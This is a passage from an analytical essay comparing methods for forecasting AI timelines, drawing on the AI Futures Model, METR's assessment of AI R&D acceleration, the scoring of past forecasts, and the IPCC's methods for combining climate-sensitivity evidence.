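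A reader of the August post questioned the threshold because uplift measures how much AI helps human engineers, whereas an Automated Coder has to be more useful on its own than those engineers are. If every task still needed a small human contribution, uplift could be enormous even though an AI working alone would finish nothing. The full AI Futures Model addresses this by simulating how human and AI labour combine, then calculating the uplift at which a company would rather keep the AIs than the engineers. This calculation gave the 32 in the table, which the team lowered to 20 by judgment.

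For the revenue method, the team related the leading company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which was rising by 15 points a year. The team expected a slowdown, so it assumed current revenue growth of only five- to sevenfold a year. At fivefold annual growth, revenue takes 17 months to increase tenfold, rather than 12.

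Kokotajlo guessed the parameters before calculating the results, and became slightly more confident when the dates agreed. Guessing first is a reasonable but incomplete precaution against fitting the inputs to a favourite answer. The team concedes that it may have been subconsciously biased, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift formula before choosing his own uplift parameters.

Each of the three methods also sets only one quantity in the AI Futures Model, the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The rest of the model converts that quantity into a date using the same assumptions about chips, researchers and automated research, so a mistake in those assumptions would move all three dates together. Because each method extrapolates a recent trend in AI, their agreement is not evidence about what a growth model or a base rate would give.

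The same team's forecast shifted much more when it changed the structure of its model. The AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model in December 2025, and its forecast date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Much of the shift came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The people were largely the same and the evidence had changed little, so a model's structure can greatly affect a forecast even when the choice of input trend does not.

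### One model, three forecasters

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put their own parameters into the August model, chose their own weights for the three methods, and then adjusted the result. Lifland and colleagues give these final dates for the Automated Coder, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
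| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart. Their 10% dates differ by only five months, but their 90% dates differ by forty years, so they would disagree about whether a thirty-year research programme is worth starting.

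Much of the late tail comes from judgment applied after the model has run. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because AIs' poor judgment or misalignment might limit their usefulness even as their narrow technical skills improved. Lowering the figures by about ten percentage points moved the 90% date from soon after 2035 to 2050.

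Lifland again moved the model's date later, for the same reasons as in December 2025. Before *AI 2027*, the team's old model gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. He had preferred 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was the closer estimate. Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier. He had compared the world with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that events were moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. A speed of 60% would put it in early 2028.

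So three people with the same model and the same news can give median estimates more than two years apart. The effect of the forecaster is probably larger than that, because these three are colleagues who discuss their estimates, and Kokotajlo's doubling time already leans towards Lifland's. A sceptic from outside the team might have rejected the model altogether.

### New evidence in November

The evidence changed on 5 November 2026, when the testing organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

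Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

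Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues estimated from the report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. (The figures agree, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72.) They used this estimate and other data from the company to forecast, in six ways, when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

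| Calculation | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of research uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
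| Davidson's toy model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Two of the simple models produce two dates each. The date from the research taste model depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The model based on uplift per ECI point gives December if staff reports of past speed-ups are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until twelve months ago.

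The range is about 16 months, which is narrow compared with the decades separating other published estimates. But the wait from November 2026 ranges from three months to about twenty, and a company planning its safety work would treat those two waits very differently.

The February date needs the most caution. The team ran the model with many combinations of parameters, discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate, and took the median of the rest. In August, Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold by November, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs with his parameters would have reached it. When the team also required the surviving runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later. Filtering can correct a model's parameters if its structure is sound, but it can't correct the structure,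 and Lifland and colleagues were still unsure why their model had made the speed-up look so unlikely. Eleven months earlier, they had moved their dates later because they expected less of this kind of speed-up.

The six calculations rely heavily on data from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate, so they aren't six separate pieces of evidence. If we replaced 1.9 with the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models, AI's share of the speed-up would be about 1.3-fold. That is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so it would have been much less surprising.

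Converting METR's figure into researchers' productivity requires more assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that AI progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress sped up, it had to become two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

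The squaring depends on labour having an exponent of 0.5 in the formula for research output. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, that exponent implies that labour speeds up about sixfold, whereas an exponent of 0.7 implies fourfold and 0.3 implies 21-fold. These differences affect the forecast date. Using Cotra's 10 as the present uplift in Kokotajlo's August formula leaves only 1.1 doublings before the Automated Coder, which shortens the wait from 21 months to about five with the same formula. The substitution is rough because Cotra's figure is for research labour in general.

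The November evidence also greatly narrowed the differences between people. In August, Lifland put the Automated Coder in 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo did. By November, the whole team agreed on 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone. For this team, one report affected the forecasts more than both the choice of method and the disagreements over parameters.

The report persuaded some readers more than others. After reading it, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He had also changed his mind much less, because he already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting about their own pace. How much evidence changes a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected it to show, so giving two people the same evidence doesn't make them equally informed.

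### Superforecasters and Cotra's model

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a comparison of very different methods. Superforecasters estimated both the probability that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists and several quantities that Cotra's biological-anchors model needs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports that the superforecasters differed substantially from Cotra on hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the superforecasters' median answers through the model. The table compares the results with Cotra's original output and her personal forecast from 2022.

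| Source of the probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, direct | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| Superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model | About 3% | About 20% | 61% |
| Cotra's inputs, Cotra's model | About 8% | About 46% | About 78% |
| Cotra, direct | 15% | 60% | 97% |

For 2050, the choice of forecaster seems to affect the probability much more than the choice of method. Switching between a direct forecast and the model changes the superforecasters' probability by less than one percentage point and Cotra's by 14. Switching from the superforecasters to Cotra changes it by 26 points in the model and about 40 in the direct forecasts. For 2100, the two choices matter about equally, with the method changing the probability by 14 to 19 points and the forecaster changing it by 17 to 22.

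Some of Cotra's 14 points come from the later date and lower bar of her direct forecast. The superforecasters' rows have a bigger problem, because the tournament had no question on how much compute a transformative model would need, and the institute kept Cotra's distribution for it. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* calls this input a very important driver of the output. The rows therefore show what the superforecasters would believe if they agreed with Cotra about the anchors, and many of them may not.

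The close match for 2050 also depends on which direct question we use. Hadshar reports that Cotra's model, with the tournament inputs, gives about 35% by 2070. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only 13% for AI that replaces human labour or is equally transformative, and 3.8% for a year of growth above 15%. These answers are about 22 and 31 points below the model's estimate, whereas the gap was almost zero for the question about Bostrom's verdict in 2050.

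The survey's first definition is arguably closer to Cotra's target than Bostrom's opinion is, so the near-perfect match may be luck. But the survey answers are not very reliable either. Only 26% of the superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Unlike the survey, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

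Epoch AI's Direct Approach is similar to Cotra's model but changes her rule as well as her inputs. It estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationship between a model's size, its training data and its performance. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, the Direct Approach's default settings give a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036. Those settings also include newer data, so we can't attribute the difference from Cotra's 46% to the scaling laws alone. Crox's recalculation is a cleaner comparison because he changed the growth rates and kept Davidson's model.

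### Many teams with the same data

All these comparisons involve a few people who chose their own methods. Social scientists have studied the same problem on a larger scale by giving one data set to many teams. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of a red card, to 2.93, nearly triple the odds. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect.

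In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams survey data from many countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. No two teams made the same major decisions or reached the same numerical results. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify, but those decisions explained less than 2.6% of the variance in the results. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs also explained little.

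The variation among Breznau's teams does not necessarily mean that AI forecasts must vary even more, even though AI forecasters have worse data and the answer lies in the future. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. They could choose among at least two measures of immigration and six measures of support, covering jobs, pensions, health care and other areas. If immigration affected support for unemployment benefits but not for hospitals, two teams could disagree and both be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they meant to reproduce a situation that social scientists commonly face, with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points apply to AI. A study could use a loosely worded target to reproduce the confusion of real timeline debates, but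 a precise target would be better for isolating the effect of method.

A many-analyst study of AI timelines could use a single milestone, such as the Automated Coder or AGI by LEAP's definition, and one package of data frozen on a given day. The package would include time horizons, training compute, revenue, economic growth and the histories of earlier technologies. Forecasters tend to choose methods that suit what they already believe, so the organisers should assign the methods at random. With 40 teams and five methods, each team could use two, and every pair of methods would go to four teams. The organisers could then fit

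forecast = overall average + effect of method + effect of team + remainder

where the forecast is, for example, the probability of the milestone by 2040. Because every team uses two methods, the organisers can separate a method that gives early dates from a team that would give early dates with anything. The remainder includes cases in which a method produces early dates only in certain hands.

The teams should submit their first forecast before they learn their second method, and half of the teams assigned each pair of methods should use them in the opposite order. Otherwise they might tune the second forecast to match the first, as the AI Futures Project worried it had done. They should also submit each distribution twice, before and after adjusting it by judgment. Submitting both versions of the August forecasts would have shown how much of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2030 and Lifland's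 2070 came from the model.

A single number from each team would not be enough. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* points out that such a summary assumes the teams' analyses are comparable and that the teams think the data can answer the question. A team assigned to economic growth models might reasonably report that the data are almost no help in estimating when AI will automate coding. The organisers would need to record that judgment separately from its forecast, because a wide distribution could also come from a team that trusts the method but finds the inputs uncertain.

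The organisers would also have to decide how much of the package each team may use. If every team sees all of it, a team assigned to base rates can let the latest time horizons influence its choice of reference class, and the study measures mainly the effect of the rule. If each team sees only the data its method normally uses, the study measures the combined effect of the rule and of leaving out the other evidence. Even then, the organisers couldn't make forecasters forget what they had already read, such as METR's report.

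## How the methods have fared so far

A many-analyst study would measure how much the methods disagree, but only outcomes can show which is right, and no forecast of transformative AI has an outcome yet. We can already score predictions about intermediate steps, such as a benchmark result or a company's revenue. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey of AI researchers, pointed out that respondents expected many of the survey's milestones within ten years, so events would soon show which experts were reliable. Sarma and colleagues recommend more forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones.

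Such a score is evidence about the long-range date only if people who expect early and late arrival predicted the step differently. For example, a forecaster might give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. She might also think AI has a 60% chance of mastering some benchmark this year if transformative AI will arrive by 2035, and a 40% chance if it won't. If AI then masters the benchmark, her 50% should rise to 60%. If she had given the benchmark the same chance in both cases, her estimate should stay at 50%.

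Epoch AI scored the 2025 forecasts of the 421 people who took its open online survey, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exact for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and for a benchmark of machine-learning research. It was too low on two other benchmarks and too high on one. People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later, so the 2025 results gave no reason to prefer either group's date.

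### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve too slowly. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI researchers did better but also underestimated the pace, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that reading a company leader's "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have been fairly accurate.

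| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
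| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row shows the largest error. More than 1,000 AI researchers gave that median in December 2024, and less than two years later OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

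Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought about benchmark progress in percentage points rather than doublings. If a low score doubles at regular intervals, getting from 10% to 20% takes no longer than getting from 2% to 4%, but it is easy to expect a gain of only two points in that time. Both are mistakes in choosing the slope and shape of a curve. Todd corrected them by the end of 2025, still forecasts from trends, and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

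The exercise has obvious weaknesses. Todd chose the items after seeing most of the outcomes, was one of the forecasters being graded, and had argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. A different choice of items can reverse the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five famous predictions that had come due by September. Four of them, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, failed because the event had not happened in time. But this sample is no fairer than Todd's, because the site collects what it calls the loudest predictions, and predictions that something will take a long time rarely become famous.

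Graders also disagree about what happened. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the site counts this as a miss. *AI 2027* predicted that AIs would "function more like employees" that year, and its own team graded that passage as fairly accurate.

Todd scored the forecasts in October, but four of the seven in the table were for the end of 2026. Results during the year can show that such a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may still turn out to be too high. The misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are far too large for this bias to explain, but it means that "almost everyone was too slow" was less settled in October than it sounds.

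### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a fairer test because the organisers wrote its questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group of forecasters had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

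| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer on all four outcomes. These outcomes are far from independent, because they all depend on how quickly language models improved after 2022. If we count them as a single surprise, the results favour the experts' view of AI by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but this would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

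Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about two climate technologies. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So a general habit of betting against change doesn't explain their low AI forecasts.

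The tournament also compared human judgment with two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of forecasting methods. Individual forecasters did not beat either formula. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend formula. The 2017 survey report mentions a long-term study in which political experts also predicted less accurately than crude extrapolation.

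That supports trend extrapolation, but only weakly for AI. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, where it is hard to be more accurate than a formula that predicts no change. For AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust, but they found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. Although the finding concerns risk rather than timing, anyone trying to choose between arrival dates of 2035 and 2060 by checking who predicted MMLU scores accurately has the same problem.

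### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

LEAP's experts expected the time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports similar medians from superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's forecast and, measured in doublings, represented nearly nine-tenths of the growth the experts had expected by December.

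Part of this error came from the panellists' starting point. They were extrapolating from 1.5 hours, but an early version of Mythos Preview existed in March, so the best model was already at about twice that. Time horizons also rise in jumps when companies release new models, so a survey that closes just before a jump will look worse than one that closes just after.

Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience with the 50% horizon. On 14 January she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and she added a few in case the recent speed-up was real. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least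 some of the time. By 5 March, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she was guessing more than 100 hours for the end of the year.

To check how much of that revision the new measurement explains, we can project ten months forward from the 12-hour horizon in February. The horizon would reach 32 hours if it doubled every seven months, 60 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months and about 130 hours if it doubled every 2.9 months. Even the lowest of these results exceeds her January median. But the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and starting from there, the slowest rate gives only 14 hours. Her January forecast was probably too low, but METR's original tasks are too short to confirm it.

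Cotra had another reason for such a high estimate. Most jobs that take a person a year are bundles of shorter tasks that a team can divide up. If AI agents could do the same, a model that handles 80-hour tasks might manage far longer projects, and its time horizon would rise sharply. She doubts that this would work fully, since splitting up a six-month project might itself take two months.

Her forecast for a more distant milestone, the full automation of AI research, hardly changed. In January she had given it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this was rather high, and in March she thought it was about right again. Her guess for the time horizon had quadrupled, but she thought AI was still worse than human researchers at judgment and creativity, which automating research also requires.

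### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains many dated numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on those measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Results varied a lot between predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

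The team got 65% by grouping the predictions into categories before averaging. Without that grouping, the mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The grade for time horizons depends on which of the team's curves we use. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a central run of their old model, but 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

One low grade arose because the team had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. They made that estimate before METR published a study in which AI slowed developers down. By the end of 2025, the speed-up had only reached the level they had assumed for the start of the year. The AI Futures Project (2026), replying to a reader, suggested that the grading was arguably too harsh, since the speed-up had grown during the year.

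By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's overall pace, which put them one and a half to five months behind it sixteen months after its publication. Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of that outcome had been less than 4%.

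The August and November results are compatible because the August figure averages many quantities, while the November one concerns a single quantity that had been behind schedule in February. That quantity is also hard to measure. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If it were 1.3 times, and AI were responsible for 80% of the increase, AI would have sped up progress only 1.24-fold, which would leave little speed-up for the August model to explain.

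Kokotajlo and colleagues based *AI 2027* on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback and experience of working at OpenAI, so we can't tell from a good score which of these helped.

Kokotajlo and colleagues report that his median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring, and to November 2027 by August. A forecaster who has taken proper account of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, so repeated moves towards earlier dates suggest that he was updating too slowly. But there were only two such moves, and the revision before them had pushed the forecast years later.

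### Wrong inputs or wrong methods?

Most of these errors came from the numbers forecasters put into their methods. Todd and Cotra gave too much weight to the old growth rate, and the LEAP panellists started from an out-of-date model. The main errors in Cotra's 2020 model were also in its growth rates. In each case, the forecaster could keep the method, replace the number and get a much earlier date.

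Growth models and base rates have hardly been tested, because they make no predictions about benchmarks. Someone using Davidson's calendar-year formula updates only on whether AGI arrived that year, so forecasters' failure to predict the Olympiad gold medal is evidence neither for nor against the formula. The August model is the best candidate for a faulty method, because its makers could not tell whether its parameters or its structure caused the November surprise.

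In a prize tournament on Metaculus, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Because the direction of the error depended on what they were forecasting, it would also be a mistake to correct for such errors by moving every forecast earlier. For example, somebody who shortened a compute-based timeline because forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks would be correcting the wrong input.

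Nearly all the recent evidence comes from the same two years of fast progress, which began when companies trained models to reason. A forecaster who always expects rapid progress would have scored well in this period without knowing anything about reasoning models, but would have scored badly in a period when progress stalled. Dozens of questions from the same two years aren't enough to distinguish that forecaster from one with a sound method.

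The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he affirms it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought this was likely.

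## How climate assessments combine several methods

Climate scientists also have to choose between methods before they can check their projections of the climate in 2100 against outcomes. They have been comparing and combining methods for more than forty years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. In its 2021 assessment, it merged several kinds of evidence into one range for climate sensitivity, but kept competing projections of sea-level rise separate and reported their outer bounds.

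### Charney's range

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled and stayed at that level. Researchers can estimate it without predicting how much carbon dioxide people will emit. In July 1979, nine scientists led by Jule Charney of MIT met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to advise the US government on the question.

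*Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, relied mainly on five computer simulations, only one of which had been published. Three came from Syukuro Manabe's laboratory and projected warming of about 3, 3 and 2°C. The other two, from James Hansen's laboratory, projected 3.5 and 3.9°C.

The group looked at how each model handled clouds, water vapour and ice instead of averaging the models' results. It concluded that Hansen's models probably exaggerated the warming and Manabe's probably understated it. It therefore took 2°C from Manabe's models as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's as an upper bound. Charney and colleagues called these bounds "at best informed guesses". To allow for errors, the group subtracted 0.5°C from the lower bound and added 1°C to the upper bound, which was less certain because of clouds. The result was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with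 a most probable value near 3°C.

The 1979 Charney report is unclear about how probable its range of 1.5 to 4.5°C was. Its summary gives 3°C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C", which in statistics means a 50% chance that the true value lies within the range. But the main text expresses the belief that the warming "will be in the range", which sounds much more confident. In 2013, after 34 more years of research, the IPCC gave the same range but defined it as at least 66% probable.

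### Multiplying the evidence

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) reached a narrower range in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*. They combined three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming recorded since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. None of these settles the question alone. The researchers add that individual scientists usually understand only one or a few of them fully, which leaves a lot to expert judgment.

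They combined the evidence with Bayes' theorem. If S is the sensitivity and E₁, E₂ and E₃ are three independent bodies of evidence, then

p(S given all the evidence) ∝ p(S) × p(E₁ given S) × p(E₂ given S) × p(E₃ given S)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability that a researcher gives to each value of S before seeing the evidence. Each other factor is a likelihood, the probability of seeing one piece of that evidence if the sensitivity were S.

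Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the sensitivity is above 2°C. She then sees evidence that is five times as probable if the sensitivity is above 2°C as if it is below. Her odds rise to 20 to 1, which leaves a 4.8% chance of a value below 2°C. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 1 and lowers that chance to about 1%. A linear pool, which Grace and colleagues used for their survey of AI researchers, would average two estimates of 4.8% and again give 4.8%.

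Multiplying can therefore give a narrower range than any single line of evidence, but only if the lines of evidence are separate. If the second only reanalyzes the data behind the first, the odds should stay at 20 to 1.

Sherwood and colleagues' main calculation gave a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C. They repeated it with different priors and with allowances for uncertainties that are hard to quantify, and the range always stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C. They attribute the narrowing partly to the agreement between the three lines of evidence, which they judged largely independent.

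That judgment matters because correlated errors limit the gain from combining lines of evidence, as they do with survey answers. Suppose each of three lines gives 3°C with a 66% range of 2 to 4°C, and their errors follow bell curves. If the errors are uncorrelated, the combined range is 2.4 to 3.6°C. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.2 to 3.8°C, so combining the lines still helps. With a correlation of 1, it is 2 to 4°C, the same as for a single line. Real evidence is less simple than this example, and Cooke and Wielicki (2018), in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, warn that rules of thumb from simple statistical models easily mislead people who combine different kinds of sources.

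The prior can also matter a great deal. *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?* (2006) questioned published estimates that gave more than a 5% chance to a sensitivity above 6°C, and stressed that any such figure depends on the prior as well as the observations. For example, a researcher who treats every value from 0 to 20°C as equally probable starts with a 70% chance that the sensitivity is above 6°C, and needs strong evidence to reduce that to almost nothing.

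The multiplication lets researchers update one part without redoing the rest. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (2026) revised the estimate of a single cloud feedback, kept the evidence from recorded warming and past climates the same, and recalculated the probability of every value of climate sensitivity.

### The IPCC's four lines

The IPCC's 2021 range comes from *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of its Sixth Assessment Report. The chapter uses the same three lines of evidence and adds a fourth. In the table, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

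| Line of evidence | Central value | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of feedbacks | 3.4°C | 2.5–5.1°C | 2.1–7.7°C |
| Recorded warming | 2.5–3.5°C | Above 2.2°C | Above 1.8°C |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4°C | Below 4.5°C | Above 1.5°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3°C | None given | 1.5–5.0°C |
| Combined | 3°C | 2.5–4.0°C | 2.0–5.0°C |

The first row is close to a simple division. Doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.93 watts of heating for every square metre of the Earth's surface (Charney's group used 4). As the planet warms, it loses more heat to space. When researchers add up the effects of water vapour, clouds, ice and other feedbacks, they get an extra loss of 1.16 watts per square metre for each degree. Warming stops when the loss matches the heating, so

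sensitivity = 3.93 ÷ 1.16 = 3.4°C

The very likely range for that heat loss is 0.51 to 1.81 watts, which is symmetrical around 1.16. Dividing 3.93 by those two numbers gives sensitivities of 7.7°C and 2.2°C, which are not symmetrical around 3.4°C. Symmetrical uncertainty about feedbacks therefore still leaves a long tail of high sensitivities, and researchers need other evidence to shorten it.

Recorded warming does little to constrain the high end of climate sensitivity estimates. The IPCC thought otherwise in 2013, but researchers have since learned that feedbacks depend on where the surface warms. The pattern of warming will probably change over the coming decades in a way that makes clouds amplify warming more, so the record so far understates long-run sensitivity. This finding explained why earlier estimates based on recorded warming had disagreed with the others. If the IPCC had simply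 averaged the conflicting estimates, it would have kept part of the error.

Evidence from past climates is better at excluding high values of climate sensitivity. Air preserved in ice cores shows that there was less carbon dioxide during the last ice age, and chemical traces in sediments indicate that the planet was much colder. If the sensitivity were very high, the ice age should have been colder than it was. The weakness of this evidence, according to *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse*, is that feedbacks can vary with the climate, so an icy planet might respond differently from ours.

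An emergent constraint is a relationship that researchers find by comparing climate models. For example, models with a higher climate sensitivity tend to simulate more warming since the 1970s. Researchers fit a line to that relationship and use it to find the sensitivity that matches the observed warming. One such study estimated 2.6°C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.0°C. A large set of models contains thousands of statistically significant relationships that arise by chance, so researchers should have a physical reason for the one they choose.

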